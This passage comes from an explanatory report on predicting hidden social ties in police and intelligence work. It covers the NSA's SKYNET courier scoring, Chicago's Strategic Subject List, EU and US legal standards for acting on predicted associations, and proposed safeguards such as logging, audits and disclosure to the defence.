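The analysts also scanned all 55 million phones and counted how many of the highest-scoring ones the NSA was already targeting:

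| Training examples | False-alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Existing targets in the top 500 | Existing targets in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

Across 55 million phones, the two lower rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. The short list looks better, because its top 100 included six existing targets, about 46 times as many as chance would give. This suggests that the program had learned something useful. The other 94 may have been undiscovered couriers or people who travelled a lot.

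Seven phones are too few for a reliable error rate, since finding or missing one changes the result by 14 percentage points. Analysts found the extra training phones by searching reports for the word "courier" and then kept those with "interesting" travel patterns, so they selected the phones partly for a trait that the program measured. If these phones were also among the 55 million, some of the 21 hits may have been examples the program had already learned from. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, one specialist said that random forests were a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

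The wider program did use associations between people. A second presentation, also titled *SKYNET*, lists shared travel and common contacts alongside signs such as frequent SIM card changes.

The briefing on couriers singled out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a member of al-Qaeda, according to Privacy SOS. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* notes that Zaidan has denied this "absolutely". A reporter who travels to interview militants may well move and make calls like a courier, and phone records alone cannot show why someone made a trip.

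The slides do not show what happened to the people the program flagged or connect any score to an arrest or drone strike, so they cannot support the claim that the algorithm killed thousands of innocent people. It is also not known whether the NSA later improved the program, abandoned it or still uses it. The agency did not answer SPYSCAPE's questions about that.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

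Chicago's list is the best-evaluated system of this kind, although it also rated people instead of predicting ties. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation evaluation, covers the first version, which the police introduced in March 2013.

The model estimated each person's risk of being murdered. It counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many of their associates' associates had. It covered the previous five years and gave recent arrests more weight. Police headquarters reviewed the scores and put 426 people on the list.

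The table shows how many people in each group were victims of homicide in the following year.

| Group | People | Victims of homicide |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 0.7% |
| Not on the list, but with at least one tie to a victim | 17,754 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, with no tie to a victim | 855,527 | 0.029% |
| No criminal record | almost 2 million | 0.003% |

Among people with an arrest record who were not on the list, those with a tie to a victim were about 12 times as likely to be killed as those without one. But the list included only 3 of the year's 405 victims. If people on the list had been killed at the same rate as others with a tie, one or two would have died, so the evaluation cannot show that the ranking predicted deaths better than a tie alone.

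Saunders and colleagues then compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list did not measurably change a person's chance of being shot or killed, and it had no effect on the city's homicide trend. Listed people were 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with police. They were also 2.88 times more likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group.

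Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it. The model was designed to find potential victims, and someone could be listed because two friends had been murdered. But the police department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects.

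The extra arrests may mean that police solved more shootings. Saunders and colleagues thought this was more likely than the list causing violence, but they had the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. Their results do not cover later versions of the list. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved list were involved in gun violence within 18 months, as victims or offenders. Chicago abandoned the program in 2019.

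### People exposed through their contacts

A person can normally protect some of their privacy by withholding information, but link prediction can work from what other people disclose. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) tested this in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, using Facebook data from US universities. They treated some students as if they had never joined the site and assumed that some members had shared their email contacts. Using only information from members, a classifier predicted whether two non-members who both knew the same member also knew each other, with an AUROC of at least 0.85.

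This was a simulation with students, and it covered only pairs with a shared contact, which made the search much easier than one through a whole population. But the same reasoning applies to police files. Two sisters who have never spoken to police may both be in the contact list on their brother's seized phone. Nectar builds profiles of victims as well as suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*, so someone who reports a crime could give police information that leads to a prediction about a friend.

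Heavily policed groups face more of these predictions because they have more recorded ties. In Chicago, 77% of the 426 people on the police list were African American, almost the same as the 77.5% among the 17,754 others with a tie to a homicide victim. This suggests that most of the imbalance was already present in the arrest data and the pattern of killings before police chose the names. Excluding race from the model would not have changed this, because the model already used only co-arrests and homicides.

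Fear of being falsely linked to criminals might also discourage people from seeing relatives with convictions, attending a mosque or joining a protest. The evidence for this is weak. RAND measured arrests and violence, but not whether people on the list avoided their friends. Jaffer cites a survey in which 40% of Londoners opposed police use of AI and 33% supported it, but this measures opinion rather than behaviour.

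The concern is most concrete for protesters. An April letter from the Office of Representative Goldman (2026) describes a video in which an ICE officer tells someone that they will go into a "nice little database" and are now considered a "domestic terrorist". Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, denied to Congress that the department was creating a database of protesters. No published evidence establishes that one exists, but a person who hears such a threat has a reason to stay home from protests even if it doesn't.

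### The case for using these tools

Agencies have a serious argument that relying only on visible ties protects the wrong people, such as bosses who communicate through messengers. The same problem led the NSA to look for couriers. If police never look for hidden ties, the victims of people who hide them well bear the harm. The UK government's *New police data sharing to target organised crime* makes a similar case, arguing that linking vehicle records across borders will help officers identify smuggling networks and their supply chains. Officers can now get a foreign number-plate result in about 10 seconds.

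Investigators also have limited time, and copying records between databases leaves them less of it for protecting victims. Police say that Nectar can assemble in minutes what now takes days. Wood (2026) reports in *Met chief says London will be 'less safe' after Khan blocks Palantir* that the Met's commissioner argued London would be "less safe" without the Palantir deal. In RUSI's *Police.AI*, Stephen Kavanagh, a former Interpol director, says that criminal threats "have moved on, and we haven't".

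A ranking can also reduce intrusion. Suppose a unit has identified 100 people who might be in contact with a trafficker but can watch only ten. Without a ranking, it might choose ten by hunch or briefly investigate all 100. With a good ranking, it could leave 90 of them alone. Police and Palantir also stress that Nectar uses only information that law enforcement agencies already hold.

There is some evidence that the rankings are informative. SKYNET's short list had many more existing targets than chance would produce, and in Chicago, ties to homicide victims identified a group at much higher risk. But agencies have not published evidence that acting on the rankings leads to better outcomes. The claim about minutes and days comes from the police, and ROCU says that Nectar's specific operational benefits "will remain confidential". Secrecy about methods and live cases is reasonable, but a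 force could let an outside body check a sample of results and publish only the totals.

Whether a ranking reduces intrusion depends on what it replaces. The NSA had to process data on 55 million phones to produce SKYNET's top 100. Nectar avoids new collection by using existing records, but combining them can reveal things that no single record did. In Chicago, the list did not replace broader police activity. Officers had more contact with the people on it, and the evaluation found no reduction in violence.

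Outsiders can test either side's claims only if they know which systems are in use. In 2023, all 43 police forces in England and Wales signed up to a national standard for disclosing algorithms, but the rights group Liberty told the London Assembly in December 2026 that adoption was still very low.

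## What the law allows and what counts as proof

The more the state does to a person, the stronger the evidence it needs. Police can often open an inquiry on a weak lead, but a court can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. No published ruling appears to address whether a predicted tie can justify a stop, a warrant or a conviction, so the last column below applies general rules that were not written with predicted ties in mind.

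| Stage | Typical requirement | Could a predicted tie meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the analysis | A legal basis and, in Germany, an identifiable danger if the analysis is intrusive | No score exists yet |
| Opening an inquiry (FBI) | An authorised purpose for an "assessment"; information or an allegation for a preliminary investigation | Yes for an assessment, arguably for a preliminary investigation |
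| Stopping someone (US) | Reasonable suspicion, from specific facts about that person | Very unlikely |
| Arrest or search warrant (US) | Probable cause | No |
| Charging (England) | A realistic prospect of conviction, and a public interest in prosecuting | No |
| Convicting | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of every element of the crime | No |

### Running the analysis

The German states of Hesse and Hamburg had laws that let police link separate databases and search across them, according to JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023). Police in Hesse did this with Palantir software. On 16 February 2023, Germany's highest court held both laws unconstitutional.

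The headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) state that automated analysis interferes with the rights of anyone whose personal data it uses. In link prediction, that includes far more people than those flagged. The score for Ana and Davi in the five-person file comes from Carla's ties, and a search of a whole police file uses everyone's ties. DataGuidance reports that Hesse's data protection commissioner had objected to the large volumes of data from bystanders, who do not know that police have recorded them and cannot avoid it.

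The justification police need to analyse data depends partly on how intrusively they collected it, so the limits on using a phone-tap transcript are stricter than those on using a record of a parking fine. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports that the court required an "identifiable danger" for seriously intrusive analysis. A general hope of finding unknown associates would not meet that test. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it also restricts the data and methods that police may use.

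Police could still use data analysis after the ruling, but under changed conditions. The ruling voided Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to amend its law (International IDEA, *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional*, 2023). Hesse did so that summer. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced plans for a legal basis for the state's own analysis system (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023), and Bavaria passed one in 2024. The civil rights group that had brought the original case challenged the Bavarian law in 2025.

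### European rules on automated decisions

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police handle personal data. Article 11 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorises such decisions with safeguards that include human intervention. Article 11 would probably apply if software automatically put Davi under surveillance because of a predicted tie, but probably not if a detective read the score and then decided.

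But having a detective approve every score may not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even when a different organisation makes the final choice. That case concerned similar wording in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so lawyers could make the same argument about a police score that officers routinely follow.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act also prohibits AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or movements. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines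 under the EU AI Act*.

As worded, the ban does not cover a predicted tie on its own. A prediction that Ana knows Davi does not estimate whether either will commit a crime. It may also concern contact that has already happened, whereas the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe the banned assessments as essentially forward-looking. The ban can apply once an agency uses ties to rate people. For example, the Commission considers a police tool likely to be illegal if it rates children as more likely to offend because a sibling or friend has a high rating. The "suspiciousness index" that Budur and colleagues proposed in 2015 would face the same objection if police used it to predict offending.

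The ban also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A predicted tie could support such an assessment, but it probably could not serve as one of those facts. In an example about tax investigations, the Commission describes predictive, inferred information as "non-objective and hard to verify".

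### Whether link prediction is high-risk

The AI Act allows other police tools but classes some as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk list in the Commission's 2021 proposal included AI that let police search large datasets to "discover hidden relationships in the data", which describes link prediction almost exactly. The adopted Act dropped that entry, so it is less clear whether link prediction counts as high-risk.

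That leaves a list of five police uses, including profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. A program that builds a picture of Davi from his predicted contacts probably counts as profiling. Whether a program that only ranks pairs of people also counts is arguable, because the legal definition of profiling mentions behaviour and movements but not acquaintances.

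Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take a tool off the high-risk list just by requiring a human to check its output. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption for minor, preparatory tasks. If several modules together influence a decision about an individual, they count as one system, so a link predictor that feeds a risk score shares the score's classification.

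None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and delayed them to 2 December 2027 for police systems on the list, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The Act excludes systems used solely for national security, so it may never cover an intelligence agency's contact analysis.

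### American limits on collection and inference

US constitutional law restricts how police obtain data more than what they calculate from it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search and generally requires a warrant. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) leaves lists of dialled numbers largely unprotected. US police who want to infer ties from phones travelling together therefore face a much higher barrier than police who work from those lists.

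*Carpenter* did not decide what police may infer from records they lawfully hold, but its reasoning is relevant. The Court worried that location records reveal a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations". A model could expose the same associations by combining call records that individually reveal little.

*NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) protects associations more directly. Alabama had ordered the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the order because members who had been publicly identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats. Link prediction could produce much of such a list without the organisation's cooperation. But the case concerned forced disclosure, so it does not clearly forbid inferring membership from existing files. People who only fear such an inference would also struggle to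 sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court rejected a challenge to Army surveillance because the plaintiffs claimed only that its existence discouraged them from speaking.

### Opening an inquiry

Investigators can act on a predicted tie well before a judge is involved. Under guidelines that the US Attorney General issued in 2008, FBI agents can open an "assessment" for an authorised purpose without any particular factual basis, so a prediction score is more than enough. They can then check records, interview people and watch someone in public. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that a crime may be occurring, and a full one requires an articulable factual basis. A prediction that two people know each other does not refer to a crime, so agents would also need other information to open either kind of investigation.

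An agency may need more evidence to enter someone in a shared database than to watch them. When several agencies use certain federal funds to run an intelligence database, federal rules require reasonable suspicion that a person is involved in crime before an agency adds them. An agency that added Davi solely because a model tied him to Ana would probably break those rules.

### Stops, searches and guilt by association

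To stop someone in the United States, police need reasonable suspicion that they can support with specific facts. To make an arrest or get a search warrant, they generally need probable cause, which means a fair probability that the person has committed a crime or that evidence is in a particular place. Judges avoid attaching percentages to either standard.

The leading case on association is *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court held the search unlawful because "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" does not create probable cause. A predicted tie is weaker evidence than Ybarra's presence in the tavern, because officers saw him there, while the predicted association is itself a guess.

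Association can still contribute to suspicion. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, and none of them would say whose it was. The Court allowed the arrest of all three, reasoning that people sharing a small car with drugs are likely to be in business together. The surrounding facts distinguish the case from *Ybarra*, and a score does not include facts of that kind.

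The accuracy figures also weigh against a stop based on a score alone. In the worked example for the Brazilian police file, the strictest threshold gave a precision of about 11%. Officers had labelled about 76% of the recorded ties criminal or mixed. If the same share applied to hidden ties, a flagged pair would have about a $0.11\times0.76$, or 8%, chance of having a tie with any criminal content. Perfect precision would raise that chance to 76%, but an officer would still not know what either person had done or where to search for evidence.

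Inference from a database can sometimes justify a stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a deputy's stop of a truck after he looked up its number plate, learned that its owner had a revoked licence, and assumed that the owner was driving. The database already established that the owner could not lawfully drive, so the deputy inferred only who was at the wheel, whereas police acting on a predicted tie have no offence to start from.

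### Is a score like a tip?

Police often act on tips of modest reliability, which is probably the best argument for letting a model's score count towards suspicion. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police that a woman would leave a certain apartment at a certain time, drive to a named motel and have cocaine with her. Officers watched her leave and drive towards the motel, then stopped her. The Supreme Court upheld the stop, though it called the case close. Nobody knew how often such callers were right, and a caller may be acting on a grudge. A model has no such motive, and an agency could at least measure how often its model is right.

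However, the caller in *White* alleged a crime. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), another anonymous caller reported that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police searched him there and found the gun, but the Court held the search unlawful because a tip must be reliable about the illegal conduct, not just about a person's identity and location. If officers follow up a predicted tie and see Ana and Davi having lunch, they have confirmed the prediction but haven't learned of any crime.

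A caller may also know something the police do not, whereas a predicted tie comes entirely from data the agency already holds. The prediction can usefully point to a pattern that no officer would have noticed among thousands of records, but it adds no new observation. If an officer writes in a warrant application that Ana and Davi both know Carla, and then adds that software predicts a tie between Ana and Davi, the officer is presenting the same facts twice.

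A trained drug dog may be a closer comparison. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court allowed a dog's alert to establish probable cause if the dog had performed well in controlled tests. But trainers know where they hid the drugs, while researchers testing a link predictor know only which recorded ties they deleted, not which ties people concealed.

Andrew Ferguson argued in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015) that the rules on police stops developed around "small data", the few things an officer can see a stranger do. An officer who can look up anyone's history and contacts can easily find something suspicious about a person who is doing nothing unusual. Ferguson also saw a possible benefit, since the same data can give officers reasons to rule someone out.

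In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), Michael Rich examined who decides whether the known facts justify suspicion. Traditionally an officer decides, and later a judge. An algorithm takes over that step, using only the data in its files. Rich concluded that a prediction should not be enough on its own, that existing doctrine is poorly suited to such tools, and that institutions other than courts need to check their accuracy. Both articles concern predictions that someone is a criminal. A predicted tie is further from establishing suspicion, because someone still has to infer a crime from it.

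### What survived in the Oversize case

In Operation Oversize, the number of observed ties fell as the legal standard rose, from 247 in the wiretaps to 189 in the arrest warrant and 113 in the judgment. In Italy, judges need serious indications of guilt to detain someone before trial, and at trial circumstantial evidence must be serious, precise and consistent.

The missing ties may still have been real. Berlusconi and colleagues found that many came from occasional calls that added nothing to the case, such as a conversation about a third person's debts. Some involved people police had never identified, whom the documents list only as a male or female voice or by a nickname. Ties involving such people make up 11 of the 58 missing from the warrant and 32 of the 134 missing from the judgment. No tie with a very high number of calls was missing. The judgment also contains some ties that the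 warrant does not, because witnesses and further inquiries can bring out new evidence before or during a trial.

Each of the 134 ties missing from the judgment rested on at least one intercepted call between the two people, but none of the 17 ties that the researchers predicted did. The best support for any of the 17 was a call in which one of the two men in the predicted tie told somebody else that the other had been arrested. Police had discarded a similar call, in which one man told another about a third member's arrest, as too slight to keep a tie between the two speakers.

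A predicted tie is a hypothesis because it is not based on an observed contact between the two people. An intercepted call has a date, two voices and a recording that a defence lawyer can challenge. Suppose a model predicts a tie between Ana and Davi because both are linked to Carla, their only shared contact. The prediction does not specify when or how Ana and Davi were in contact. It can also disappear without anyone learning anything about their relationship. If police discover that the man Carla met was someone else with Davi's name, Ana and Davi no longer share a contact, and their score falls to zero.

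A predicted tie falls even further short at the charging stage. Prosecutors have to prove what someone did, and conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, not merely contact. A tie may help to show an agreement, but if it is only predicted, prosecutors would first have to prove that it exists.

### Expert evidence

Expert testimony about a predicted tie must satisfy Rule 702 in US federal court. The side offering it must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, and reliably applies reliable methods to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether other experts accept it.

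Link prediction has many published tests, but the usual held-out test doesn't measure the error rate for ties that people hid on purpose. Even a correct figure could mislead a jury. An expert could truthfully testify that the strictest threshold in the police-file example is 10,000 times as likely to flag a pair with a hidden tie as a pair without one. But only about one candidate pair in 78,000 has a hidden tie, so a flagged pair has just an 11% chance of having one.

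An expert would also rely on other people's reports. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert cannot pass on an absent analyst's testimonial statements to explain an opinion, because the defendant has a right to confront the analyst. Many ties in police files come from officers' intelligence reports or informants. If a prosecution expert repeated such reports in court, the defence could raise the same objection, though its success would depend on whether the reports count as testimonial.

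### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but not when an ordinary witness repeats an AI system's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer might read a list of predicted associates from a screen in the same way.

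Proposed Federal Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 tests to AI output offered without an expert. The federal rules committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed, and the public could comment until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases.

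Proposed Rule 707 is not law and may never be. In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also give the other side notice before trial. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

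The committee's draft explanatory note is still a useful checklist. Under it, judges would ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. It would be hard to show that a predictor tested on meetings had been validated for a case about phone calls, since the same scores performed very differently on the two Montagna networks.

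Neither rule would affect warrants, because the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply when a judge considers a warrant application. A predicted tie could therefore help police get a warrant without passing any test for expert evidence, and the judge would have to notice that it was only a prediction.

### Why the defence needs to know about a prediction

Suppose a model predicts that Ana knows Davi, officers follow them, and both turn up at the same café. At trial, the prosecution presents the sighting but does not mention the model, so the defence cannot ask how many other pairs officers watched. If they watched 100 pairs, and any two unconnected people from the area had a 2% chance of crossing paths during that time, officers would expect to see two "meetings" even if every prediction was wrong. A jury that hears about one meeting, but not about the 98 or so pairs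 who were never seen together, will give it too much weight.

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires US prosecutors to disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to the outcome. Prosecutors in England must disclose anything that might reasonably be expected to undermine their case or assist the defence. A record showing that the model ranked someone else higher, or that its earlier leads mostly failed, could qualify. But neither duty clearly requires prosecutors to reveal that a prediction started the inquiry, and they may regard the prediction as background once they have stronger evidence.

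The origin of a lead also affects what evidence a court will admit. Judges can exclude evidence that police found through an unlawful stop, but the defence can ask for this only if it knows why the stop happened. Officers may also have another lawful reason for the stop. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a stop for a genuine traffic offence is valid whatever the officer's real motive, so police could follow a flagged driver until he failed to signal and then stop him. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to conceal its tips by recreating the investigative trail from other sources, a practice known as parallel construction. Police could conceal their use of a predicted tie in the same way.

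### Safeguards and the failures they address

**Marking predictions.** If a file stores predicted and observed ties in the same way, its users can't tell guesses from records. If software saved the predicted Ana–Davi tie as an ordinary one, it would raise the scores of other pairs, and an officer could copy it into a warrant application as a known association. The Law Enforcement Directive already requires police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and the same reasoning applies to a model's output. A label marking a tie as predicted only works if it stays attached when one agency exports the data to another.

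**Independent corroboration** guards against acting on a wrong prediction. The new evidence has to come from outside the records that produced the score, so the shared suppliers of the Oversize retailers don't count. It also has to support the specific step investigators want to take next. A photograph of two people together confirms a tie and may justify further inquiry, but a search needs evidence of a crime.

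**Logs.** Scores change whenever the file does, so a year later nobody may be able to tell why an officer stopped Davi. A useful log would record the score, the pair's rank, the threshold, the model version, the ties it used, who saw the result and what they did next. The Directive requires police to keep logs when they consult, combine or disclose data, but those logs could omit most of these details. Logs let a court or an inspector trace a bad decision, although they do not prevent it.

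If predicted ties have an expiry date, someone must justify keeping each one on record, which guards against the outdated monitoring that the Gangs Matrix allowed. US rules for federally funded shared intelligence databases already require a review at least every five years, which seems long for an unconfirmed prediction. Deleting an expired prediction completely could destroy material that a defendant later needs, so an agency could hide it from officers and keep a sealed copy for the courts.

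**Error audits.** An agency could investigate a random sample of the model's flags to estimate what share are real ties. If 11 out of 100 were real, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, and the audit would intrude on many people with no connection to each other. A less intrusive check would take contacts discovered independently, such as on a phone seized in another case, and look up how the model had ranked those pairs beforehand. This would measure how many real ties the model misses, but not how many of its flags are false, so an agency would need some of both checks.

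**Disclosure.** Requiring prosecutors to reveal any prediction that led police to a defendant would address the café problem and make parallel construction harder. If police object that disclosure would expose their methods, judges can examine the material in private and decide how much the defence should see, as they already do with other sensitive material. The defence would need both its client's score and the number of pairs that officers followed up. Disclosure would not help people whom police watched but never charged, because they would have no trial.
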